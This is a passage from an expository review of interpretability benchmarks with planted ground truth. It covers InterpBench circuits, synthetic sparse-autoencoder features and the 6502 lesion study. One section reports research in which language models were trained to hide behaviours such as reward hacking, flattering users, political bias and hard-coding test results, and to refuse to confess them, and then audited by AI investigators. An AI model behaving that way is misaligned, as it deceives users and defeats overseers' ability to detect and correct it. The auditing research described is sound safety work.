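| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
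| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beat subnetwork probing on components. This is the benchmark's most useful result, because Conmy and colleagues had found the two methods about equally good when they scored them against circuits proposed by human researchers. Errors in those proposed circuits may have hidden a real difference. Alternatively, the difference may exist only on small models built in this way, which the InterpBench results cannot rule out.

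The table supports weaker conclusions about the other methods. Gupta and colleagues count ACDC as significantly better than subnetwork probing on edges, but the effect size is close to 0.5, the value for two equal methods. With 16 models, such a small effect could not produce a p-value of 0.028 in the unpaired test they name, so they probably compared the methods model by model. If so, ACDC was ahead fairly consistently but by small margins. They also describe EAP with integrated gradients as being as good as ACDC because the difference was not statistically significant, but with so few models, the test could easily have missed a real difference.

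The benchmark cannot test whether a method identifies the right inputs to an attention head. Each head receives three separate inputs, two that determine where it reads from and one that determines what it copies. Strict training constrains only the head as a whole, so the trained model may use these inputs differently from the blueprint. Gupta and colleagues therefore counted the whole head as found if a method selected any of its inputs.

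### Small gradients

Plain EAP did worst, but this may be due more to the test models than to the method. Gupta and colleagues found that the models' gradients were very small, and they suggest that training to 100 per cent on both intervention scores may have caused this.

A simple calculation shows how small gradients could mislead EAP. Suppose a model chooses between two answers and scores the right one higher by 10. With the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᶻ) for a gap of z, both the loss and its slope are close to 0, and the slope is about −0.000045. Now suppose that swapping one edge would change the gap from 10 to −10, making the model confidently wrong. The loss would rise by 10. EAP multiplies the change of −20 by the slope at the starting point and predicts a rise of only 0.0009. The average slope over the whole path from 10 to −10 is −0.5, which gives the correct prediction of 10. Small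 gradients would therefore hurt plain EAP much more than the version with integrated gradients, which matches the results.

Critics had already reported problems with EAP on other models, so its low score may still be partly deserved. But a gradient-based method should not score lower because a benchmark's makers trained its models unusually hard.

A later comparison makes EAP's poor result look less certain. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, reran the five methods on 16 models they chose, 15 of them from InterpBench. Across every possible cut-off in each ranking, plain EAP had a median AUROC of 0.960, close to ACDC's 0.979 and well above the 0.848 and 0.855 of the two versions of subnetwork probing. ACDC still led subnetwork probing on components.

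The ranking also depends on how the AUROC curve is drawn. Tan and colleagues prefer to compare circuits at ten fixed sizes, from 0.1 per cent of the edges to all of them. Scored this way, EAP with integrated gradients had the highest median, and ACDC fell behind two new methods that it had beaten when the curve included every cut-off. The models and ground-truth circuits were the same in both cases, so the choice of scoring method can change which method ranks first even when the correct circuit is known.

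A method could have a high AUROC and still not produce the right circuit. In the median model, only 5.7 per cent of the edges belong to the true circuit. One of the new methods had a median AUROC of 0.946, but when Tan and colleagues limited it to the number of edges in the true circuit, only about half of the edges it selected were correct, and it found less than half of the true edges.

### What the answer key leaves out

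The models passed the swap tests almost perfectly because Gupta and colleagues had trained them to. As an independent check, the researchers tried kinds of ablation that they had not used in training.

Replacing single components outside the circuit with their averages had almost no effect, which is reassuring, but setting them to zero sometimes changed many outputs. In the model that compares opening and closing tokens, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed 75 per cent of the outputs. In the frac_prevs model, zeroing one outside component changed 43 per cent. The largest effect in the other 14 models was about 11 per cent. Oddly, in the model for detecting spam, zeroing the circuit itself changed nothing, but zeroing a component outside it changed up to 10 per cent of outputs.

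Gupta and colleagues accept that this "may indicate that INTERPBENCH circuits are not entirely true", but add that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable. Component C in the 3x + 2 example shows how both points could be true. C carries no information about the input, so one can reasonably leave it out of an account of how the network processes the input, but without it the network gives the wrong answer. As this explanation would predict, most of the components outside the circuit that had large effects varied little from one input to the next. Gupta and colleagues say that they do not yet understand what the exceptions do.

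In a further test, which is harder to dismiss, the researchers simultaneously replaced all the components outside the circuit with their averages, the standard way to measure faithfulness. Accuracy fell below 85 per cent in half of the 16 models. It fell to zero in the frac_prevs model, where an answer counted as correct only if it was within 0.05 of the original. Even with a tolerance of 0.25, which is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1, 16 per cent of that model's answers were wrong.

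The planted circuit of some models would fail a faithfulness test, even though swapping any single component outside it has almost no effect. Many small effects may add up. The outside components may also compensate for one another, which they could have learned to do because the strictness loss for the 16 main models swapped only one of them at a time. Gupta and colleagues attribute the problem to the size of the intervention, which can push a network into states that it never normally enters, and they expect the same problem in realistic models. That is plausible, but it means that InterpBench cannot easily be used to test whether faithfulness is a good measure, because a low score could mean that either the measure or the benchmark's description of the circuit is wrong.

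Gupta and colleagues changed the strictness loss for the 69 later models to discourage backups. They gave each component outside the circuit a 50 per cent chance of being swapped, and swapped all the selected components at once. The models that produced the main results were trained without this change.

### From finding components to explaining them

Each component in an InterpBench circuit corresponds to a variable in a program, so the models can also be used to test written explanations of what a circuit does, which a list of edges does not provide. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, used 84 of the models to build AgenticInterpBench. They traced each of the circuits' 163 components back to its program, wrote a short description of its role and gave it one of five labels: indicator, aggregator,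 router, mapper or combiner. In the frac_prevs model, for instance, the MLP layer that detects "x" is an indicator and the head that averages the results is an aggregator.

They then built HYVE, an agent (a language model that can run tools, in this case computer code). HYVE receives the circuit and five input-output examples, and must explain each component and the task as a whole. It first examines a component's activity and proposes a hypothesis about its role, then designs and runs an intervention to test that hypothesis. If the evidence goes against the hypothesis, HYVE can try again, for up to three attempts in all.

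Khan and colleagues tested HYVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also scored the descriptions, and the lower score counted. On a sample of ten tasks, these scores agreed well with those of human judges. The researchers also ran HYVE with three of the models on part of a real language model, Meta's Llama-3-8B. Other researchers had proposed a circuit for adding three numbers in that part of the model, and Khan and colleagues selected ten components to explain.

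| Language model | Correct labels | Description score (out of 1) | Tasks identified | Correct descriptions in Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | not tested |

The labels seem easy to get right but not very useful. Calling every component a mapper would be right 44 per cent of the time, and Qwen3-Coder got two thirds of the labels right even though its descriptions were mostly wrong.

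Another reason the share of tasks identified is a poor measure of interpretability is that an agent can correctly describe what a model does without learning anything about how the model does it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general programming agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. It identified as many tasks as HYVE did with the same language model, but it intervened on the transformer in only 15 cases. In four cases, it worked out the task from the examples without loading the transformer.

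HYVE's procedure seems to help. Without the testing stage, Gemini identified 69 per cent of the tasks instead of 83, and Claude 65 per cent instead of 75. On a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations, but many of their tests were incomplete. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but only 52 per cent of its attempts to run code succeeded.

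Gemini had the best scores for descriptions and tasks on the benchmark but got only one component right in Llama-3-8B (last column). According to Khan and colleagues, it often mistook a correlation for a cause. Some components in Llama-3-8B carry signals that match the answer but have little influence on it, and other heads act as backups. Strict training makes both less likely, so Gemini had few chances to make this mistake on the benchmark.

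The comparison covers one circuit with ten components, and the researchers worked out the reference answers themselves through interventions, so it shows only that a benchmark ranking *can* fail to carry over. The failure is more worrying than a chance result would be, because the way the benchmark's models were made could plausibly explain it.

### Several circuits in one model

Each InterpBench model performs a single task, so Gupta and colleagues did not use the collection to test sparse autoencoders, which are networks that try to separate a model's activity into individual features. A model with only a few features can represent them with little overlap, so separating them is not difficult.

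Anders and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits*, tried to remove this limitation. They used strict training to make several known circuits, each performing a different task, share one MLP layer. They hoped that individual neurons in the layer would become polysemantic, that is, respond to several unrelated things, but they do not claim that this happened. Circuits can share a layer and still use separate neurons, so anyone who wants to test a sparse autoencoder on the released models, called *polysemantic benchmarks*, should first check whether the neurons are polysemantic.

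The original training algorithm adjusted the weights three times for each pair of inputs, once for each loss, so one adjustment could undo part of another. Anders and Garriga-Alonso suggested adding the three losses together and making a single adjustment. Gupta and colleagues did this for their 69 later models and found the training more stable.

### Which circuits can be planted

Tan and colleagues needed more planted circuits because they wanted to train a network to recognise them. In their method, Graph Circuit Learning, the network is trained on many models whose circuits are known and then predicts the circuit of a model it has not seen. The method's median AUROC, as mentioned above, was 0.946.

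Tan and colleagues found much less variety in InterpBench than its 86 models would suggest. They set aside 48 as duplicates because these had the same circuits as eight of the models they kept. Many of the programs apply a function such as a square, a cube or a sine to each number separately. One MLP layer can do any of these by lookup, so different tasks may have the same correct circuit. The circuits are also small. Khan and colleagues labelled 163 components, fewer than two per circuit. Tan and colleagues also found that one of the released models was defective.

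Tan and colleagues therefore tried to plant 30 more programs from TracrBench, using the same training procedure. One did not compile in time, and only eight of the other 29 produced a transformer that reproduced the program's behaviour on new inputs. They do not explain why the other 21 failed.

The 21 failures don't establish a failure rate for planted circuits in general. Gupta and colleagues had already planted 59 of the 121 TracrBench programs, so the new candidates may have come mainly from the harder ones that were left. Strict training is also sensitive to its settings. Gupta and colleagues weighted the strictness loss anywhere from 0.4 to 10, depending on the task, and on some tasks the results varied considerably with the random initialization. More tuning might have made some of the 21 succeed.

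A model failed the behavioural check because it gave wrong answers, and we cannot tell from this whether it had learned the intended circuit, part of it or something else. We therefore cannot conclude that gradient descent preferred a different mechanism for these tasks.

The failures mean that such a benchmark is a selected sample of circuits. A circuit is included only if someone can write it as a program, the compiler can handle it, and training can reproduce it while satisfying all three losses. If this process favours simple circuits, a method's average score will overstate how well it works on harder ones. But selection could also help by removing circuits so unnatural for a trained network that no method needs to find them. Without knowing why the 21 failed, we cannot tell which effect is larger.

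A method that learns from such a collection could also rely partly on a side effect of strict training. Gupta observed that this training shrank the outputs of some components outside the circuit. Tan and colleagues ran a version of their method that scored each edge separately, with no information about its neighbours, and it still reached a median AUROC of 0.926. This version may have used the side effect, but an edge's activations and gradients also contain legitimate evidence. Testing the trained method on models not trained with SIIT would help to separate the two.

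On his web page, Gupta is pessimistic about planting larger circuits. He recalls that it took far too long to get the method working even for compiled programs, and writes that the work was elegant but "completely useless". His main concern is the number of interventions. With 20 components outside a circuit, there are about a million combinations to swap, and each additional component doubles the number. Random sampling avoids trying them all, but a backup could survive among the untested combinations.

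That judgement may be too harsh, since the benchmark separated ACDC from subnetwork probing when human-proposed circuits had not. But his argument about scale is consistent with the 21 failures. To help explain them, researchers could train the same architectures on the same tasks with the behaviour loss alone, which would take fairly little compute. If the transformers still failed, the tasks would be too hard for them or the training too short; otherwise, the obstacle would be the requirement to follow the chosen circuit.

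## Planted shortcuts, features and behaviours

Planting a whole circuit is difficult, and researchers have managed to plant only small ones. To test interpretability methods, they therefore often plant less: a cue in the training data that reveals the answer, a set of known features, or an odd habit in a full-sized language model. These tests can use larger models or far more features, but researchers know the ground truth only for what they planted.

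### Cues that a model must rely on

*Input attribution* methods score each part of an input, such as each word of a film review, by how much it contributed to the model's answer. *Occlusion*, for example, deletes one word at a time and measures how much the answer changes. These methods can be used to catch shortcuts. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, give the example of a skin-cancer detector that may work by spotting surgical markings.

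Researchers usually don't know which words a model relied on, so they score attributions by deleting words. A common score is *comprehensiveness*. For a review x of L words, to which the model gives the confidence f(x), it is

(1/(L + 1)) Σₗ [f(x) − f(x without its l highest-ranked words)]

with l running from 0 to L. A large value means that the model's confidence falls quickly as the supposedly important words disappear. *Sufficiency* puts the words back in the same order and averages the remaining gap, so a small value is better.

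Zhou and Shah point out that if these scores define a good explanation, one can search for the explanation that scores best. On a sentiment classifier, their search reached 0.720 for comprehensiveness minus sufficiency, compared with 0.649 for the best of five established methods and 0.006 for random explanations. They also prove that occlusion gets the best possible result on two other deletion scores, because its definition uses the same deletions. Conversely, for any attribution method, one can invent a score that ranks it first. A deletion score is therefore not independent evidence that an attribution is correct.

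A planted cue can supply such evidence. Suppose we take a large set of film reviews, assign the labels "positive" and "negative" by coin toss, and insert the word "amber" into every positive review. Nothing else in a review now predicts its label. If a trained model's answer depends on the cue in a fraction q of reviews, it can get all of those right but only about half of the rest, so its accuracy is at most

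q + (1 − q)/2 = (1 + q)/2

A model that labels 95 per cent of new reviews correctly must therefore rely on the cue in at least 90 per cent of them. If an attribution method highlights "wonderful" and gives "amber" no importance, it is wrong about most of the positive reviews.

The coin toss is essential because, with the original labels, a model could do well by using ordinary sentiment words, and its accuracy would not show that it used the cue. It might also use both, and then deleting either one could leave its answer unchanged.

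Even with random labels, the answer key has gaps. In a negative review, the model's answer depends on the absence of "amber", so there is no word to highlight. We could insert "cobalt" into the negative reviews, but a model could still classify every review correctly by checking only for "amber". A method that gave "cobalt" no importance would then be correct but would be scored as wrong. The test also doesn't show how the model gets from the cue to the answer. And a single word that determines every label is probably easier to find than a shortcut that a model uses occasionally, alongside legitimate evidence.

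Zhou and Shah report that the explanations from their search also performed competitively on a suite of tests with known answers. So deletion scores may still be useful in practice, though they can't replace a known answer.

### Activations made from known features

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate a model's features. It rebuilds each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long, learned list. Ideally, each entry in the list, called a latent, corresponds to one feature.

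Nobody knows the true features of a language model, and the makers of InterpBench thought their own models too small for this kind of test. Researchers therefore often generate the activations themselves, without any model. They choose N directions d₁ to d_N, decide at random which are active, and add them up:

x = c₁d₁ + … + c_N d_N + b

Here cᵢ is the strength of feature i, which is zero for most features at any one time, and b is a constant vector. The researchers train the autoencoder only on x and compare what it learns with the directions and strengths they chose.

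*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a standard version of this test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time, and some features are active much more often than others. Most features belong to hierarchies, in which a feature like "dog" can be active only when its parent, "animal", is. Some features also tend to occur together.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of autoencoder, each with 4,096 latents, and treated every latent as a detector for the feature it matched best. They scored each detector by F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of the feature's appearances that it detects. The Matryoshka autoencoder did best, at about 0.88. Its training also requires the first part of its list of latents to rebuild the activations alone, which encourages it to put general features first. Simple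 classifiers averaged 0.974, so the activations contain enough information to do better, though the classifiers had the advantage of training on labels for each feature.

The autoencoder has 4,096 latents, so at most a quarter of the features could have one of their own. Features that no latent matches do not lower the average F1, so a score of 0.88 does not mean that the autoencoder found 88 per cent of the features.

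The results look much worse in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which counts how many of the true features were recovered. The test used 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, and each autoencoder had the same number of latents and the correct target of 20 active at a time. When some features were much rarer than others, three of the four kinds of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of all the features, although they explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. The fourth kind, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of latents for every input, recovered 43 per cent. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent and the other three almost none.

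Matryoshka autoencoders came first in one test and were among the failures in the other. The tests differ in several ways that could explain this, including how much the features overlap. I roughly calculate that a feature's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.35 in the 100-dimensional test and 0.15 in SynthSAEBench. Settings also have a large effect. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), cites an experiment with 128 features in which TopK recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it kept 20 latents per input and 23.4 per cent when it kept 50. A recovery figure is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the data and settings behind it.

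### Why good reconstruction can hide bad features

Suppose "dog" is active only when "animal" is, both have strength 1, and their directions d and a are at right angles. The activations are either a, for other animals, or a + d, for dogs. An autoencoder with latents for a and d needs two active latents to reconstruct a dog activation. With latents for a and a + d, it needs only one and reconstructs the activation just as well. Training rewards sparsity, so it favours the second solution, even though the a + d latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with the true "dog" direction.

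Training may not even reach that solution. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 autoencoders on nested features of this kind. None recovered the full set of features or merged the nested ones. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but the learned directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.5 to 0.7 with the closest true feature, and about ten times too many latents were active. The runs covered only ten of the 165 planned combinations of settings, so other settings might work better.

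In SynthSAEBench, Matching Pursuit autoencoders had the best reconstruction of the five kinds but poor recovery. These autoencoders choose their latents one at a time, each time picking the one that best fits what remains of the activation. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, reconstruction improved further while recovery, which can be measured only because the true features are known, got worse. They conclude that the flexible selection procedure exploited accidental overlaps between features.

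Choosing latents step by step can still work. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) present BeFOND, a method that repeatedly revises its estimate of which features are present. Once one feature accounts for part of an activation, BeFOND lowers its estimates for overlapping features that would explain the same part. Vafaii and colleagues report that it recovers features better than standard autoencoders on SynthSAEBench, especially rare features, and that its advantage grows with the overlap. BeFOND assumes that features switch on and off and add up linearly, which is also how the benchmark generates its data, so it might do less well on other kinds of features. But they also found improvements on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B.

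### Using known features to test the scores

On a real language model, claims that autoencoders have improved depend on indirect measures, which may be poor. Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which they fixed some components at random values or kept them close to random. The restricted versions scored almost as well as the ordinary ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and on a test of whether single latents match concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and about the same for targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72). An autoencoder can evidently score well on these measures without having learned many of the model's features.

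Synthetic data can help identify the better measures of autoencoder quality. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, trained 35 autoencoders on SynthSAEBench and checked whether the ones that recovered the features better scored higher on each measure. On one measure, which removes latents to correct a biased classifier, better autoencoders scored lower when many latents were removed at once. Across all of Chanin's checks, the most reliable measure was a large set of probing tests, in which a simple classifier must detect a concept from a few latents.

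On Gemma-2-2B, BeFOND improved results on probing tests of this kind, which makes the improvement more credible. Its other improvement was on RAVEL, a test of targeted edits that Chanin could not check on synthetic data because it needs a language model to edit. He also could not check automatic descriptions of latents, because the synthetic features have no connection to words.

All these tests have the same limitation. We know every feature's direction and exactly when it is active, but no network uses the features to compute anything. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) stresses that recovering a plausible decomposition does not show that a model uses it, and that showing this requires an intervention.

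Chanin and Garriga-Alonso present their benchmark as a minimum test, arguing that an autoencoder that fails when the features really are linear directions is unlikely to work on a language model. They concede that some real features may not be linear, and that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated. The two synthetic tests give different results on which autoencoders fail, which weakens the minimum-test argument.

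### Language models with hidden behaviours

Researchers can also plant a behaviour in a full-sized language model and ask investigators to find it. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) used a model with a reward-hacking objective. The model sought high marks by exploiting flaws in the system that graded its answers, and the researchers had trained it to conceal this. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) report in *AuditBench* that three of four human teams, who did not know the objective in advance, discovered it.

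Such an exercise is hard to repeat, because people who have learned the answer cannot take part again. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator and many more models. They chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and faking solutions to programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. They planted each behaviour in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B twice, once by training on conversations that demonstrate it and once by training on invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using two methods, which made 56 models in all. Every model showed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama did.

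The investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and usually had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged that any guess described the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
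| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with many generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with many generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Continuing a reply begun by the investigator, with many generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automatic auditing program | 30.9% |
| Adjusting activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools use only the model's text. Tools that examine or change the model's activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, but made the investigator slightly worse on models given the stronger training. Across all tools, success averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest.

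These rates depend on the investigator as well as the tool. On models trained to hard-code test results, a sparse autoencoder surfaced features about the input and output formats of programming problems. That was a good clue, but the investigator then asked general questions about coding and missed the behaviour. A better investigator might have found it with the same tool.

A success shows that the investigator named the right behaviour, which the researchers chose and measured. The researchers don't know how the model produces that behaviour, so a success can't show that anyone has explained it. In one group of models that are sceptical of AI regulation, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone, in 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and in 15 by having the model continue raw text, a method that reveals nothing about the mechanism. All these successes count the same,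 and an investigator that gave a false account of the model's internal workings would still get full marks if it named the right behaviour.

Changing the behaviour by intervening on the model would not establish how the model normally produces it either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers changed a model's answer by altering its activations along one direction. Part of that direction tracked the relevant concept but had no effect on the output. The other part could affect the output but was normally inactive, so the intervention worked through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use.

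Wrong guesses are also hard to interpret, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove the quirks that Llama already had. An investigator could correctly report one of these and still fail.

### Traces of narrow training

A planted behaviour may also be easier to find than one that arises by itself. The most direct evidence comes from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025). Narrow fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on data about a single subject. Minder and colleagues studied 33 models narrowly fine-tuned with other researchers' methods. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, for example about baking cakes. Others had trained on bad advice or a word-guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences.

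The method compares the model before and after fine-tuning on text that has nothing to do with the planted subject. Minder and colleagues ran both versions on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and recorded the activations in the middle layer at each of the first five tokens. For token position j, they calculated the average difference

δⱼ = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

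If fine-tuning had changed only how the model handles the planted subject, these averages should contain little about that subject. To read them, the researchers translated each δⱼ into words the model associates with it. They also added a multiple of δⱼ to the model's activations while it answered unrelated requests. For the cake model, the words included "Culinary". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with the multiple of δⱼ added, the model produced something like the title of a baking manual.

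They then gave these activation results to an investigator based on OpenAI's GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to both versions of the model. It identified the general subject of the training for 91 per cent of the models. With the activation results but no prompts, the rate was 82 per cent. An investigator without the activation results managed only 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. The traces remained readable when they compared the model with a version from before its chatbot training, so the narrow training stood out even against that much larger change.

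Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can improve its predictions by always assigning a higher probability to text about cakes. To test this, they replaced the part of the activations that lay along δⱼ with the corresponding part from the original model. This made the models worse at predicting the planted documents, but two of the three became better at predicting ordinary text, which suggests that the constant bias had been harming their predictions there.

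This is a problem for testing interpretability tools on such models. A tool could appear to uncover a hidden belief when it has only detected the general subject of the training data, which is present in the activations on almost any input. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be easier to audit for this reason. The same effect might partly explain why the activation tools helped most on models trained on documents, but those models differ from the others in several ways, and no tool in the comparison used the difference between two versions of a model.

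### Mixing in ordinary data

If uniform training data causes the traces, more varied data should reduce them. Minder and colleagues mixed 40,000 planted documents with up to 80,000 samples of ordinary text. Adding just 4,000 samples weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of planted and ordinary text, no investigator averaged more than 2 out of 5, the score for naming the general subject. With twice as much ordinary text as planted text, adding δⱼ to the activations did almost nothing to make the models write about the planted subject, although some relevant words still appeared for one of the three models.

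The mixing also made the models less likely to treat the planted false facts as true, especially the smallest Llama model, whose traces had vanished after the first 4,000 samples. Some of the reduction in traces may therefore have come from weaker learning rather than more natural learning. Acceptance of the false facts fell much less in the other two models, so weaker learning is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

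More realistic training thus seems able to remove most of this particular trace, though with some drawbacks. Minder and colleagues say they cannot rule out other artefacts, which a method that looks for only one kind of trace would miss. In their results, fine-tuning in the style used to make chatbots left little or no readable trace, and specialising a model in a broader field left a weaker trace than narrow training did. This suggests that a realistic test would have to use models with similarly faint traces. A tool tested only on narrowly trained models should at least be tried again on mixed versions in which the planted belief is equally strong. If it then fails, its earlier success probably depended on the trace.

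## A real machine as the test: the 6502 processor and the Atari console

When researchers plant a circuit, a feature or a behaviour in a network, the planting may make it easier to find. They can avoid this problem by testing their methods on a machine that engineers built for an ordinary purpose and already understand. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) applies the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502 processor and compares the results with what engineers know about its design. The 6502 was the processor in two early home computers, the Apple I and the Commodore 64, and the Atari VCS games console ran on a nearly identical chip.

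Joshua Brown had described something similar as a thought experiment in 2014. In *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, a neuropsychologist gathers a hundred computers that have been hit with hammers. The ones that cannot display video properly all have damaged video cards, so she concludes that the card is necessary for video. She is right, but she has learned almost nothing about how a computer produces a picture.

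### The chip and the three games

Other researchers had already mapped the chip. They removed its casing with hot acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and traced the wiring, which gave them a list of 3,510 transistors and their connections. A simulator based on this list calculates the voltage on every wire and is accurate enough to run commercial games.

Each transistor is a switch in which the voltage at one terminal determines whether current can flow between the other two. A few transistors make a logic gate, a few gates make an adder for single bits, and a row of those adders can add whole bytes. The chip also has registers, which hold one byte each, and a decoder. The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, uses the decoder to switch on the parts that the instruction needs, and puts the result in a register or back in memory.

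Many electrical engineering students learn this account, and Jonas and Kording used it as their standard for a satisfying explanation. A successful analysis should lead towards a description of these parts, how each part's output depends on its inputs, and how the parts work together.

They ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, to compare different behaviours as a neuroscientist would with an animal. They simulated ten seconds of each game without a player, because the simulator was too slow for play and nobody had yet reconstructed the hardware that reads the joystick. The data therefore cover little more than the games starting up.

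### What the analyses found

The first analysis used only the wiring. An algorithm grouped the transistors around three registers by their connections and the distances between them. One group contained transistors that follow the clock and store the chip's state. Two others mostly worked as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controlled when the registers exchanged data with a shared set of wires. These groups reflect real differences in function, but a neuroscientist might mistake them for different types of cell, even though the chip has only one physical type of transistor. Someone who knew the groups would still be far from understanding how the processor works.

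Jonas and Kording then looked for *tuning*, a change in a neuron's activity that follows some property of a stimulus. They treated each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse and compared each transistor's recent activity with the brightness of the last pixel drawn. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness. We know from the design that none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting the brightness. They suspect the tuning reflects different stages of the game. For example, if one routine clears the screen and another draws the scenery, a transistor that only the second routine uses will seem tuned to bright pixels.

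During Space Invaders, most pairs among 64 transistors were very weakly correlated, which suggests that the transistors work independently. But a model that assumed independence failed badly at predicting how many would switch together. Recordings from real neurons show the same combination, and neuroscientists often hope that it will reveal how the neurons interact. In the chip, this combination appears even though the interactions are very simple.

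Averaging the activity over regions of the chip, as brain imaging does, produced rhythms that differed from region to region. Jonas and Kording consider the rhythms a by-product of the computation. They also tested the regional averages for *Granger causality*, which means that one signal's past improves predictions of another signal's future beyond what the second signal's own past allows. The analysis correctly found that the decoder affects the status bits (which record facts such as whether the last result was zero) and that the registers affect the accumulator, the register for arithmetic results. But it also found communication between two independent parts of the decoder in Donkey Kong, and it missed the accumulator's influence on the other registers in Pitfall.

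The last analysis applied *non-negative matrix factorization* to all 3,510 transistors at once. This method approximates a large table of activity X as a product WH, where H contains a few patterns over time and W records how strongly each transistor follows each pattern. Jonas and Kording used six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they knew. One pattern closely followed the chip's clock and another its opposite phase. A third followed the signal that switches between reading and writing memory.

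The method did find real variables in the chip. But Jonas and Kording could identify the patterns only because they already had a list of named signals, and they report the matches that were easiest to interpret. Someone who knows only that a chip has a clock and reads from memory also understands little about what it does with the data.

### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

In the experiment most like an ablation, Jonas and Kording lesioned the processor's transistors one at a time. They forced each one permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame.

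| Games that failed to draw a frame | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| None | 1,565 |
| One | 186 |
| Two | 200 |
| All three | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, so one of them must be slightly wrong.)

A neuroscientist who found 186 parts that were each necessary for only one behaviour might conclude that each part specialises in its behaviour, which would make some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". The chip's design rules out such specialisation, because all three games run on the same hardware and differ only in the instructions on their cartridges.

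A simplified example shows how the result can arise anyway. A one-bit adder takes two bits and produces a sum and a carry. For 1 + 1, the carry is 1 and the sum is 0, which together make 10, the binary number for two. Suppose a damaged transistor holds the carry at 0. The adder then gets only 1 + 1 wrong. If only Donkey Kong adds 1 and 1 before its first frame, only Donkey Kong fails. Yet the transistor's function is to help produce a carry in whatever program is running.

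If we tested a fourth game that also needed the carry, the same transistor would move from the second row of the table to the third, even though the chip had not changed. The label "necessary for one game" therefore depends on which games the researchers chose, and it would probably not hold if they tested more.

The lesion result is still correct as a causal claim, since this game does not start when this transistor is forced on. The mistake is to infer the transistor's function from it. A researcher who finds that removing an attention head from a language model spoils one task but not two others can make the same mistake, and usually has no design to check that inference against.

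Jonas and Kording partly blame the experiment. They argue that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, because each lesion would have shown what that operation needs. Starting a game uses many operations at once. Interpretability researchers can often avoid this weakness by choosing a narrow task, such as completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", and comparing inputs that differ in only one respect. The lesion study is therefore stronger evidence against careless ablation than against ablation as a whole.

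The 1,565 transistors whose lesions had no effect are also hard to interpret. Some may play no part in starting these games. Others may already have been on whenever it mattered, or another part of the chip may have compensated for their loss. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* discusses this problem in the lesion study and notes that damage to one element of a network can change activity in distant parts, even without a direct connection. Because the elements are not independent, testing each one separately does not resolve the problem. The pair of components in which B corrects any shortfall in A's output is a simple example. Detecting such backups in the 6502 would require lesioning transistors in pairs, of which there are about 6.2 million.

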